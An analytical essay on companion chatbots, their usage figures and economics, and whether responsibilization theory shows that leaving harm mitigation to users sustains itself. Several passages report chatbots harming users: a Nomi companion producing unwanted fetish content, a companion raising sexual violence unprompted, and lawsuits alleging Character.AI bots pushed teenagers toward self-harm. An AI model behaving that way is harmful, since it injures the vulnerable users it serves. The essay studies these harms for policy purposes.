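# Responsibilization and Companion Chatbots: Whether Leaving Harm Mitigation to Users Sustains Itself, and What Follows for Mandatory Design Duties

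## Companion chatbots, their harms and the question of who must prevent them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for a continuing personal relationship, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. A large language model, which is software that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce plausible replies, responds to the user's typed or spoken messages in the voice of a character. The system keeps some record of earlier conversations, so a friendship, a romance or a long role-play can continue from one day to the next. In *AI Companions*, a set of recommendations from the organization All Tech Is Human, Polgar and Ferentinos contrast these systems with AI agents, which carry out tasks. Developers often tune a companion for emotional responsiveness instead, and give it a memory that simulates a lasting relationship.

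The platform is the company that runs a companion chatbot. It controls the model, the memory, the output filters, the price, and whether the service exists. Users also put in a good deal of work. They name the companion, write its history and correct its tone. But the result usually sits on the platform's servers, where an update can change it overnight. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and the paper mentions only two who ran models on their own machines.

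### Companion apps and general assistants

People use companion apps such as Replika, Nomi, Kindroid and Character.AI for the relationship or the character. On Character.AI, unlike the others, users write and share the characters, so one person may try dozens. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants that people ask for things like recipes and code, but some of those people come to treat them as a friend or partner.

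The two groups earn money differently. Replika and Kindroid sell subscriptions, with paid tiers that add features such as better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Eom and colleagues argue that these firms are really selling continuity, since users have to keep paying to keep the relationship as it is, and that the firms therefore earn their income from users' reliance. That seems right but incomplete, because selling continuity also gives the firms a reason to keep the companion stable, as Eom and colleagues acknowledge.

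Character.AI lets people chat for free and charges for extras. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports in *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* that a subscription costs $9.99 a month, mostly for faster replies, priority access and early features. The company added advertising in mid-2025. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which made its accounts unusually public. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites the chief executive's sworn declaration to the court: in August 2026 subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and advertising $2.5 million, while the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Lawsuits had added to the costs, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court the business was unsustainable even without the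 lawsuits.

These figures suggest that a companion platform does not always gain when people talk longer, contrary to a common assumption. Longer sessions show more advertisements but also require more computing, which made up 45% of Character.AI's costs. The company may well lose money on a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for five hours a day.

Companionship is one of many uses for a general provider's product. OpenAI charges the same for ChatGPT whether the subscriber wants a confidant or help with a spreadsheet. Companies with large existing products can also offer character chat cheaply or free because, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*, they benefit from increased use of their other products. Meta, for example, can place AI characters inside Instagram and WhatsApp. A general provider may therefore retire a model for reasons of cost or engineering without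 giving much weight to the people who had grown attached to it.

A companion app's ownership can also change. On 2 December 2026, the company behind Character.AI named a buyer for the app, its brand and its models, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). State regulators were opposing the deal ahead of a court hearing later that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If nobody had wanted to keep the app running, the company would have shut it down, along with its characters.

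### How many people use them

Estimates for the United States range from 4% to 35% of adults, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. The low figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 49% of adults used chatbots at all, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in five adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

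Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll from May, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months, as two thirds of the group had. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. These are roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), also from May, gives the highest estimate, but it counts everyone who had ever tried a companion app; 8% called themselves frequent users.

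Probably around one in twenty American adults use a chatbot as a companion in the ordinary sense of the word, which is still more than ten million people. Most of them probably use general assistants. Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which contains the tables behind the May poll, reports that even within the broad group of "companion users", 54% used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, against 1% for Character.AI.

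User counts understate how much companion apps are used, because people can use them heavily. According to the declaration that Rijo examined, Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it. That average may not reflect current use. The company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025 and later ended it, and it is unclear from the declaration whether the average was measured before or after these changes.

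Estimates of teenagers' use vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in September and October 2025 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Polgar and Ferentinos cite a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so regularly. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things. Account figures don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that state attorneys general, who are trying to stop the sale of Character.AI's user data, put its American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The number of accounts is not the number of users, however, and many accounts may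 be dormant.

### Dependency, unsolicited content and the grades of harm

Companion chatbots raise many worries, including privacy, flattery and misinformation. Two harms are central here because they place very different demands on the user.

Emotional dependency is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that causes distress when access to the chatbot or its behaviour changes. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed had grown attached to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found warm. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared from the menu. The user described the shock, found GPT-5 cold, and openly acknowledged being dependent: "I am not blind. I see that I am."

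In the May 2026 poll, 24% of "companion users" told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. This may reflect fondness rather than dependency. The definition of dependency requires both trouble cutting down and distress at a loss or change, and the poll did not measure the two together.

Unsolicited content is sexual, violent or otherwise distressing output that the user neither asked for nor wanted. The term does not cover content that a user requests and later regrets. Another interviewee had set up a companion on Nomi to help process emotions. After a couple of weeks, it began producing material about a lactation fetish. The user tried customer support, then every trick that other users had posted on Reddit, and deleted the companion after two or three more weeks.

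Dependency develops slowly through conversations that the user wants and often benefits from, whereas unsolicited content can harm the user in a single message.

Eom and colleagues sort problems with companion chatbots into three grades of severity, drawing on earlier research into children's internet use that distinguished risk from harm. The mildest is ordinary annoyance, such as a clumsy interface or a late feature. Next is risk of harm, a condition that may injure someone over time but has not yet done so, such as deepening dependency or a weakening sense of what is real. The person injured may be someone other than the user, as when a user's attachment to a companion strains a marriage. The third is realized harm, which has already happened, as when one interviewee had lasting nightmares after a companion brought up sexual violence without warning.

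Whether a problem is an annoyance, a risk or a realized harm depends on the person and the occasion as much as on the product. The removal of GPT-4o was at most an annoyance to a user who wanted help with spreadsheets, but it turned a risk into a realized harm for a user who had become attached to it. This makes dependency hard to regulate, since there may be no identifiable harm for months, and Eom and colleagues note that slow or ambiguous experiences are easy to recast as the user's own problem. Unsolicited content is simpler in this respect because there is a message and a time when it appeared.

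The most serious cases involve deaths. Harrison Dupré reports that a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and that in 2026 the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm.

### Where prevention can sit

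Responsibility for preventing harm from companion chatbots can fall on users or on platforms. A user-side measure is a safeguard that works only if the user or a parent acts on it. Examples include a notice that the user is talking to a machine, a warning after a long session, and parental controls over screen time and privacy. A design duty is a legal obligation on the platform concerning how the system is built and behaves, whatever the user does. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) gives examples from twelve recent American state laws. Most of them require reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content for minors and to stop the chatbot from offering minors points or rewards for staying. All twelve require a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts and refers the user to crisis services.

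The two differ in who must act for the safeguard to work, which the name on the legal obligation does not reliably show. All twelve laws also oblige the platform to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but the disclosure protects only someone who takes it in and behaves differently as a result. Platforms must likewise build parental controls, which do nothing until a parent switches them on. Removing the reward points, however, protects even a teenager who has never opened the settings page. Crisis protocols are a mixture, since the system detects the crisis but the user still has to call for help.

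There is a reasonable case for leaving users to prevent much of the harm themselves, at least when they are adults. The same late-night conversation may steady one person and isolate another, and the platform often cannot tell which is happening. Built-in safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. One interviewee was discussing feelings with ChatGPT when the replies changed tone and a blue badge appeared at the bottom, which the interviewee experienced as a punishment. The case for design duties starts from the platform's greater control. It can change the model for everyone at once, while the Nomi user had only support tickets and forum tips.

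Sociologists use the term responsibilization for getting individuals or organizations to take on managing a risk that a state or firm could have managed directly. The literature on it long predates chatbots, but companion chatbots make one of the questions it raises concrete. Once users have taken on the job of preventing dependency and unsolicited content, does the arrangement sustain itself? Perhaps people who cope in private complain little, so nobody feels much pressure to change anything. Or perhaps the harms they fail to prevent accumulate in court cases and news reports until legislators step in.

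Knowing whether leaving harm mitigation to users sustains itself does not settle what the law should do. If the arrangement sustains itself, waiting for it to correct itself would be a mistake. But many durable arrangements are good, so someone who wants mandatory design duties would still have to show that this one is bad and that the duties would improve on it. If the arrangement tends to break down, design duties might be unnecessary, or their introduction might be how it breaks down.

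## What responsibilization theory says

The idea of responsibilization grew out of the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In lectures in the late 1970s, he used the word "governmentality" for rule that works more by shaping how people govern themselves than by command. He meant "government" in an old, wide sense that included raising children, running a household and controlling oneself. English-speaking readers mostly met the idea in Burchell, Gordon and Miller's essay collection *The Foucault Effect* (1991).

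A government that wants people to eat better could tax sugar or ban certain ingredients. It could also publish dietary advice, pay for cookery lessons and leave the rest to individuals. This second approach works only if people come to see their diet as something they ought to manage. Nobody orders them to do anything, and they may well be glad of the advice. On Foucault's account, the government is still exercising power, because it has a result in mind and reaches it through people's own choices.

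The sociologists Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller applied this account to welfare states from the 1980s onwards. Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand (2017) explain in *Responsibilisation in Governmentality Literature*, a review of the field, that Rose and Miller saw governments moving from providing services to steering others who provide them. Social insurance had spread the costs of illness, unemployment and old age across the population, but individuals increasingly had to foresee and prepare for these risks, with help from counsellors, self-help books and official guidance.

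The criminologist Pat O'Malley studied a similar change in crime policy. In *Risk, power and crime prevention* (O'Malley, 1992), he examined policies that treat crime much as an insurer does, as a rate to reduce rather than a set of offenders to correct. A society can pool such a risk or leave individuals to insure and protect themselves, for example by buying a policy and fitting better locks. O'Malley called the individual version prudentialism. He argued that the role and form of risk-based methods depend mostly on the political programmes they serve, and he rejected the view that these methods spread because they are efficient. The rise of neo-conservatism, for instance, had cut back some of them and expanded punishment. By the same reasoning, a time-limit setting on a chatbot could accompany strict regulation or replace it, depending on the politics.

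O'Malley later wrote a dictionary definition of responsibilization, which Juhila and colleagues quote in full. It covers making individuals responsible for a task that used to be someone else's duty, usually a state agency's, or that nobody used to recognize as a responsibility at all. Companion chatbots fall under the second part, because no public agency ever had the job of keeping people from growing too attached to software. When a risk is new, it is more useful to ask who could have managed it than who used to manage it.

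### Garland on British crime prevention

The best-known account of responsibilization as a deliberate strategy is Garland's *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (1996). Garland was writing about Britain, where high crime had become normal and officials had begun to admit in government documents that the police, courts and prisons could not control it alone. Ministers found this hard to say openly, since protection from crime is one of the main things citizens expect of a state. Some responded with tough talk and harsher punishment. More quietly, central government also began trying to get other people and organizations to prevent crime.

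The simplest technique was publicity. The government advertised in the mass media and sent leaflets to households, hoping to create a sense of duty and so change people's habits. It also gave expert support to Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents watch one another's homes, and set up partnerships between public agencies and private organizations on local projects, through bodies such as Crime Concern and the Safer Cities schemes. Garland remarks that politicians' commitment to Neighbourhood Watch far exceeded its success in preventing crime, which suggests that a safeguard's popularity shouldn't be taken as evidence that it works.

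Two parts of Garland's account often drop out when later writers apply it to consumers.

The first step in choosing targets for responsibilization is to identify the people or organizations with "the competence to reduce criminal opportunities effectively", which Garland takes from Hough and colleagues' 1980 work. The next steps are to ask whether they have a responsibility to do so and whether anyone can enforce it. This approach doesn't obviously point to citizens, since a driver can lock the car and park under a street lamp, but a manufacturer can build a lock into the steering column of every car it sells. So the government pressed carmakers to improve security. It also showed retailers data on how fear of crime affected their trade, and one proposal would have made shops pay for prosecuting shoplifters if they did too little to prevent theft.

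Applying this first step to companion chatbots would mean examining the platform closely, particularly in cases of unsolicited content. The result is less clear for dependency, because the platform often cannot tell which users are coming to harm.

The other neglected part of the theory is that the state remains active. Garland says the strategy is not a "simple off-loading" of state functions. Criminal justice agencies grew during the same period, and central government took on the new work of coordinating, funding and informing everyone else. Garland thought that where the strategy succeeded, it would make the central state more powerful but weaken the idea of the state as the public's main protector. New legislation therefore does not show that responsibilization has ended, since a law can require parental controls and still leave the daily work to parents.

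### Shamir on responsible firms

Garland treated firms as one target among several, but the sociologist Ronen Shamir made them his main subject. In *Corporate Social Responsibility*, Shamir (2008) defines responsibilization as "expecting and assuming various social actors to have reflexive moral capacities". This means treating people or organizations as able to reflect on their duties and act on them without coercion, which differs from obedience. A responsibilized driver, for example, slows down even where there is no speed camera, because she has come to care about driving at a safe speed.

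Once governments and campaigners ask this of individuals, they can ask it of companies too. Shamir describes how they began expecting companies to prevent social and environmental harms that had once been the government's concern. He argues that this expectation strengthens markets, even though it might look like a restraint on them.

Shamir's main example is the Equator Principles, a voluntary code that a group of banks adopted in 2003 for financing large projects such as dams and mines. A bank classifies each project by its social and environmental risks. For riskier projects, the borrower has to assess the likely harm, consult the communities affected and set up a way for them to complain. By the time Shamir wrote, 51 banks had signed, and together they oversaw more than 80% of the world market for projects of $50 million or more. But the code expressly gave nobody legal rights against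 the banks. Campaigners criticized it as weak, and Shamir points out that many of them asked the banks to be better regulators, and so already accepted that banks should be regulating.

The rest of the argument concerns what managers call the business case for social responsibility, the claim that companies have their own reasons to behave well because good conduct wins customers and keeps employees loyal. If that is true, binding rules look unnecessary or even harmful. Shamir found companies making a similar argument in a 2002 European Union consultation, where they warned that regulation would "stifle innovation". He concludes that the business case protects companies from regulation, and that companies treat moral concerns mainly as commercial opportunities.

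The position papers are good evidence of how companies argued but weaker evidence that the argument worked, since a government may decline to regulate for many reasons and Shamir does not identify a law that failed because of the argument. The same reasoning is easy to recognize in newer settings. Gentile, Orts and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibilization of Business and the Informational Ethics of ESG*, trace today's corporate environmental, social and governance policies back to corporate social responsibility. A chatbot company that publishes its own teen-safety principles would also fit Shamir's description, because it accepts responsibility on terms it wrote and can revise.

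### Four steps to a responsible consumer

Giesler and Veresiu's *Creating the Responsible Consumer* (2014) offers the version of the theory that applies most closely to chatbot users. The two marketing scholars studied the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. They collected the Forum's publications from 2004 to 2013, took field notes at its meetings and interviewed 15 corporate delegates, some of them several times. They conclude that the Forum helped create four kinds of responsible consumer: the poor consumer as entrepreneur, the green consumer, the health-conscious consumer and the financially literate consumer. Each came about through the same four steps.

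The first step is personalization, which turns a social problem into a matter of individual conduct and contrasts the responsible consumer with an irresponsible one. In the second step, authorization, experts give the new view scientific and economic support. In the third, capabilization, companies and others supply the products and services people need to manage the problem themselves. In the last, transformation, people change their behaviour and come to see themselves as responsible.

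The green consumer shows how these steps fit together. In the early 2000s, alarming climate reports strengthened demands for stricter environmental law. At Davos, the chairman of the World Economic Forum called global warming "everybody's business" and moved the discussion towards consumers' decisions. Climate and behavioural science gave this shift authority by linking emissions to what people buy and drive. Companies provided the tools, such as a device that one soft-drink company gave South Africans for checking how much water they had saved at the tap. Eventually, buying an efficient light bulb could feel like helping to solve climate change, and demands for stricter law had become less pressing.

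For example, a man might talk to a companion chatbot for four hours every night. After news reports about dependency, the platform publishes a statement about healthy use, which implies that some people use the product unhealthily (personalization). It then cites psychologists who recommend regular breaks and a balance between online and offline friendships (authorization). It adds a usage dashboard and an optional time limit, and other companies start selling apps and courses for people who want to cut down (capabilization). The man switches on the limit, overrides it most nights and feels ashamed of his lack of self-control (transformation). He doesn't question the platform's decision to have the companion message him whenever he has been away for a few hours.

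This is responsibilization because the man now manages a risk that the platform could have reduced itself, for instance by stopping the messages. That holds even if each step was well meant and the advice about breaks was sound. Giesler told YFile, York University's news site, that when businesses persuade politicians to promote responsible consumption instead of policy changes, they gain a "license to create new markets" while consumers face all the pressure to solve the problem.

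The evidence for the four steps is uneven. Giesler and Veresiu observed the people who promote responsible consumption, and say they studied the political economy around consumers rather than consumers' experience. They can therefore show personalization, authorization and capabilization fairly directly, but they mostly infer transformation from changes in markets and policy. Other research suggests that transformation often fails. *Reconceptualizing Consumer Responsibility* cites Eckhardt and Dobscha (2019), who found that consumers resist being made responsible and feel "philosophical discomfort" about it.

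Transformation also combines doing the work with accepting that the work is rightly one's own, but people can do the work for quite a while without ever accepting it as theirs. The Nomi user tried one forum tip after another, but only after contacting customer support, which suggests the user thought the company should fix the problem.

### Blame, liability, privatization and prudence

Responsibilization differs from blame in that it assigns people a task before anything has gone wrong. A fire service that persuades households to fit smoke alarms has responsibilized them, even if it never blames anyone for a fire. But blame often follows, because once a task belongs to someone, a bad outcome looks like that person's failure. Juhila and colleagues describe this in programmes for homeless people, offenders and others on the margins of welfare services, where the programme tends to get the credit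 when a client does well and the client tends to get the blame when things go badly.

Legal liability, meaning who must answer in court, is also a separate matter. A user may do all the daily work of avoiding harm from a chatbot while the platform remains liable for the harm that occurs. The reverse is possible too. Liability can still affect who does the work, because the threat of it is one way to make somebody take on a task, as in the proposal to charge shops for shoplifting prosecutions.

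Garland and Shamir differ on whether compulsion counts as responsibilization, which matters for design duties. Garland includes forceful methods among its techniques, and an early step in the strategy he describes is to ask whether anyone can enforce the responsibility. Shamir distinguishes responsibility from compliance with rules. A statute that forces a platform to remove certain features might therefore count as responsibilizing the platform on Garland's account, but as old-fashioned command on Shamir's. Both readings are defensible, but an argument that switches between them will be flawed.

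Privatization moves a service to a commercial provider. When a government pays a company to run a prison, ordinary citizens take on no new tasks. Responsibilization may create customers for private firms, as it did for security companies in Britain, but it can also rely on volunteers, families or public agencies without any sale.

Self-chosen prudence is the hardest of the four to separate from responsibilization. Someone may decide, unprompted, to stop talking to a chatbot after midnight. It would be odd to call this responsibilization, since nobody got the person to do it. A follower of Foucault could answer that the desire for self-control comes from a culture full of advice about it, which is probably partly true. But if every sensible habit is an effect of government, the theory is no use for identifying the cases that ought to worry us. A workable rule is to look for an identifiable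 organization that wanted people to take on the task and did something to bring that about.

### A steering lock, a seat belt and a time limit

Knowing the risk, or even the type of device used against it, is not enough to tell who has taken on the responsibility for preventing harm. For example, a steering lock fitted by the carmaker works whenever the driver parks and takes out the key. If officials persuaded the carmaker to fit it, they responsibilized the carmaker and relieved the driver of some of the work. If a statute required it, the lock was the result of a design duty. A driver who buys a metal bar and clamps it across the wheel every evening faces the same risk of theft, but has to do the protecting.

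Manufacturers install seat belts, but drivers have to fasten them. A publicity campaign urging people to buckle up is responsibilization of the kind Garland described, while a fine for driving without a belt again raises the disagreement over whether coercion counts. The usual criticism of responsibilization has little force here, because asking drivers to buckle up doesn't replace a better safeguard that the manufacturer is holding back. The manufacturer can add airbags and strengthen the frame, but these generally protect people better when they are wearing seat belts.

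Whether an optional time limit on a chatbot shifts responsibility onto users depends on the rest of the product. If a platform has removed reward points for daily visits and stopped sending messages that call users back, the time limit is a convenience, and a user who ignores it loses little. If the platform keeps those features and points to the time limit when anyone complains, it leaves users with a job that it could have done itself.

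A limit that is on by default protects a user who never opens the settings, although anyone can still turn it off. A limit that nobody can turn off puts the platform in direct control, but it also restricts adults who have good reasons for a long conversation. These designs differ in how much responsibility they leave to the user, so any exact point where responsibilization begins would be artificial.

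### Is the concept too broad, or too tied to neoliberalism?

A common complaint is that the concept has come to cover nearly everything and therefore explains very little. Juhila and colleagues apply it to citizens, to social workers who must account for their results, and to charities that must compete for contracts. Shamir applies it to multinational banks. Since O'Malley's definition includes tasks that nobody used to recognize as responsibilities, almost any new expectation could qualify.

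The complaint is fair, but using the term more strictly can meet most of it. Anyone who alleges responsibilization should be able to name the risk, the person or organization that has taken it on, who else could have managed it, and how the one who took it on was persuaded to do so. An optional time limit will sometimes pass this test and sometimes fail, so the term still distinguishes between cases. The stricter version misses influences with no clear author, such as a general feeling that capable adults control their screen time. Researchers in Foucault's tradition would regard that as a serious loss, but it seems acceptable when deciding what a particular platform should have to do.

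A different objection is that the theory covers only one kind of responsibility. Much of the literature ties responsibilization to neoliberalism, the political doctrine that extends market thinking to the rest of social life. The studies collected in *Competing Responsibilities* (Trundle and Trnka, 2017) argue that the neoliberal figure of the "responsible subject" hides the many individual and collective responsibilities people live with. Some of these responsibilities reinforce the focus on managing oneself, while others challenge it or exist alongside it. For example, describing the Reddit users who posted advice about unwanted content on Nomi only as unpaid labour that spares the company a repair would misdescribe them, because they were also looking after one another.

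Defenders can accept the point without giving up the concept, because a platform can rely on people's help even when they help each other out of care. Why people act is a separate question from who benefits from the arrangement. Trundle and Trnka's objection does count against any writer who infers people's motives from the function their work serves, as writers in this literature are tempted to do.

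The tie to neoliberalism is also weaker historically than it sounds. In *Reinventing prevention*, O'Malley and Hutchinson (2007) found that insurers and others with an interest in protecting property promoted fire prevention based on managing risk, and that it was largely in place by around 1900, well before neoliberal governments existed. For the later period, Juhila and colleagues prefer Rose and Miller's term "advanced liberalism", because parties of the left as well as the right adopted these methods, in countries from Finland to Australia. So the concept doesn't depend on neoliberalism, at least as a description of how people come to manage risks. Shamir's larger claim, that making firms responsible sustains market rule, is harder to separate from neoliberalism, because neoliberalism is its subject.

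Juhila and colleagues describe responsibilization as both empowering and manipulative, and accept that some programmes leave people more independent and better able to decide things for themselves. Other writers on the subject often sound as though a person who learns to manage a risk must have been tricked. But a chatbot user who learns to notice when the conversations are cutting into their sleep may be better off, even if the lesson came from a company with its own reasons for teaching it. Calling an arrangement responsibilization does not settle whether the person can manage the risk, or whether somebody else would manage it better.

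## What it would mean for the shift onto users to sustain itself

An arrangement sustains itself if its own effects maintain the conditions it needs. Leaving users to manage the harms of companion chatbots can continue only while platforms have no strong reason to take the work back and no legislature, regulator or court makes them. So the arrangement sustains itself only if leaving the work to users keeps both pressures weak.

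A useful test of whether the shift onto users sustains itself is whether it would last without outside support. A state might go ten years without a chatbot law because a trade association defeats a bill every spring, or because the legislature never gets round to the subject. In both cases the shift lasts, but only because of something outside it. Lobbying is a borderline case, since a platform might pay for it with money it saved by leaving harm mitigation to users. The shift would then help to fund its own protection, although the platform might have lobbied anyway.

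Political scientists call such effects policy feedback, meaning that an existing policy changes the politics that decide its future. A standard example is Social Security, the American public pension scheme that began in 1935. Its payments gave older people a reason to organize and its officials a reason to lobby, and both groups defended the scheme and helped it expand. Researchers often call a policy "self-reinforcing" whether it holds steady or expands, but it is clearer to keep the word for growth. An arrangement can sustain itself without growing, for example if each year's chatbot users blame themselves about as often as the previous year's did.

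An arrangement is self-undermining if its effects build the pressure that ends it. This can happen when a policy imposes unforeseen losses on people who are able to organize, when politicians find that voters mind a loss enough to make it worth campaigning on, or when more alternatives become available. It is easy to imagine all three happening together with chatbots. Parents of harmed teenagers could form a group, a candidate could take up their cause, and one state could pass a law that others copy.

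The same policy can build both support and opposition. The European Union's support for biofuels at first won over farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some of these supporters turned against it, and the EU cut the policy back without abolishing it. Finding a feedback loop that protects an arrangement therefore doesn't show that the arrangement will last, because the loop also has to be stronger than whatever is working against it.

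### Does the theory predict anything?

There is a good case that the governmentality literature does not imply that responsibilization will last. In *'Governmentality' and the Problem of Crime*, first published in 1997, Garland (2003) says that the literature "does not offer a general thesis that can be 'applied'" to crime control. He valued it for suggesting what to examine, such as the ways of thinking behind a policy and the history that made the policy seem natural.

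The historical accounts also give little reason to expect the shift to be permanent. O'Malley describes risk-based techniques as dependent on political programmes, which come and go, and Garland describes a British government that wavered between sharing out the work of crime prevention and promising harsher punishment.

Other parts of the theory do imply that the shift onto users persists. Shamir's business case makes binding rules look unnecessary, and Giesler and Veresiu's responsible consumers press less for stricter laws. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff make the most explicit claim in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (2026). Building on Foucault's later work, they argue that young people's resignation about AI "stabilizes the very sociotechnical structures that produce it".

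Platforms may benefit when users blame themselves, but it doesn't follow that this benefit keeps users blaming themselves, just as umbrella makers benefit from rain without causing it. Showing that an arrangement sustains itself requires describing a chain of causes that leads from the arrangement back to itself, so that others can check each link.

At least four such loops are plausible for companion chatbots. The first step in each, where somebody gives users the task of mitigating harm, comes from responsibilization theory. Most of the later steps come from research on privacy, behavioural science and politics.

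### Users who blame themselves

A user who keeps overriding a time limit and blames herself is unlikely to complain. The platform and the regulator therefore receive few complaints, take this as a sign that the limit works, and change nothing. More users then try the limit, fail to keep to it, and blame themselves.

Siebold and colleagues have evidence for the part about self-blame. In 2024 and 2025 they held workshops on social media and AI with German school students aged 15 to 18. Students often said they had tried app locks or screen-time controls but ended up switching them off. They tended to see this as a personal weakness and rarely attributed it to products built to hold their attention. The workshops were not about companion chatbots, however, and they are better evidence of how students explained their failures than of whether students would have complained if they had not blamed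 themselves.

The claim that self-blame keeps users silent is less certain. A smoker can blame himself for smoking and still vote for a ban on cigarette advertising, and a dependent chatbot user could likewise blame himself and still support mandatory design duties. Self-blame probably reduces complaints to the company more than it reduces support for a law. A legislator who relies on complaints would therefore miss support that might appear in opinion polls.

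### Users who give up

People can also stay silent even when they hold the company entirely responsible. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation a rational response to commercial surveillance, and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

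Their subject is privacy, but the same thing could happen with a companion chatbot. A user who dislikes the messages his companion sends whenever he has been away for a few hours might write to customer support twice and get a stock reply. Leaving would mean losing the companion, so he stays and stops complaining. Because he is still active and paying, the company can count him as satisfied when it talks to legislators. They see no need for a rule, and the next user who objects gets the same stock reply.

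Siebold and colleagues add that resignation affects public debate. When people keep using systems they distrust, they make it easier to believe that the technology is inevitable. Executives can then argue against regulation by saying that competitors will overtake any company that slows down. This philosophical argument about how power works is plausible, but Siebold and colleagues do not measure whether resignation has stopped any law.

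They also give a reason to doubt that resignation is stable. They warn that people who feel powerless may be drawn to authoritarian politicians who promise to restore control. If so, people who have given up on complaining might still support a drastic ban once somebody proposes one. More simply, a decent survey could dispel the appearance of acceptance by showing that most users want the messages to stop.

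### Selling self-control

Once people see managing their chatbot use as their own job, some will pay for help, and the sellers will say that the right tool puts the buyer in control. A customer whose first app fails may buy another. The sellers' income then depends on individuals remaining responsible for the problem, so the sellers have a reason to defend that arrangement.

There is a market for this kind of help. Natale and Trere (2020), in *Vinyl won't save us*, mention the growing number of "detox tours", on which people give up their smartphones for a while in a remote place. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein write in *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from their 2026 book, that self-help books, diet programmes, financial advisers and life coaches all emphasize what people can do to take control of their own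 lives.

The loop also requires these sellers to hold back regulation, and there is much less evidence for that. Research on policy feedback suggests that a group will defend a policy effectively if the benefits are concentrated on it and it can organize. Companies that run detox holidays probably don't qualify, although a large platform that charges for parental controls might. Other sellers would gain from regulation. A law requiring age checks, for instance, creates customers for companies that check ages. Natale and Trere also mention schools that ban or limit devices in class, so worry about overuse evidently leads to collective rules as well as private purchases.

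### Individual remedies and support for collective ones

The remaining loop concerns public support for regulation. When a company or government promotes an individual remedy, people come to think it deals with the problem and press less for a law. The legislature then does nothing, and the individual remedy remains the only one available.

Chater and Loewenstein are the best-known proponents of this argument. They distinguish the "i-frame", in which a social problem comes from individuals' failings, from the "s-frame", in which it comes from the rules everyone lives under. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they say they had long believed in cheap, individual solutions and now think this was a mistake, because the results were modest and, worse, the focus on individuals drew attention and support away from changes to the system.

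They also argue that companies have encouraged this on purpose. In 1971, an American television advertisement showed an actor in Native American costume shedding a tear over litter, with the message "People start pollution. People can stop it." The sponsors of Keep America Beautiful, the group behind the advertisement, included drinks and packaging companies. According to Chater and Loewenstein, these companies were meanwhile fighting laws that would have required refundable deposits on bottles.

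Researchers have tested whether individual remedies "crowd out" support for collective ones, though mostly with climate policy and never, it seems, with chatbots. Scientific American reports that the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and found that those who filled in a checklist of their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. According to Stanford News (2017), he later gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time, and opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with only one very easy action made no difference. Werfel's explanation is that people who do a lot come to feel that individuals are making enough progress. If that carries over to chatbots, support for regulation would fall most among parents who have set up every control, and hardly at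 all among those who have only seen a warning.

Loewenstein and two colleagues tested a different version of the question in six experiments. In one, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. When participants could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, support fell to 55%, even though they were free to choose both. The drop ranged from 19 percentage points in one experiment to 8 or 9 in another, where it could have been due to chance. A nudge about pensions had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests that the effect occurs only when the two policies address the same problem. Graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy, showed the effect too.

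But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the green energy nudge would achieve. This may be the most useful result for chatbot policy, because it suggests that if platforms had to publish how often users override their time limits, those limits might do little to weaken support for design duties.

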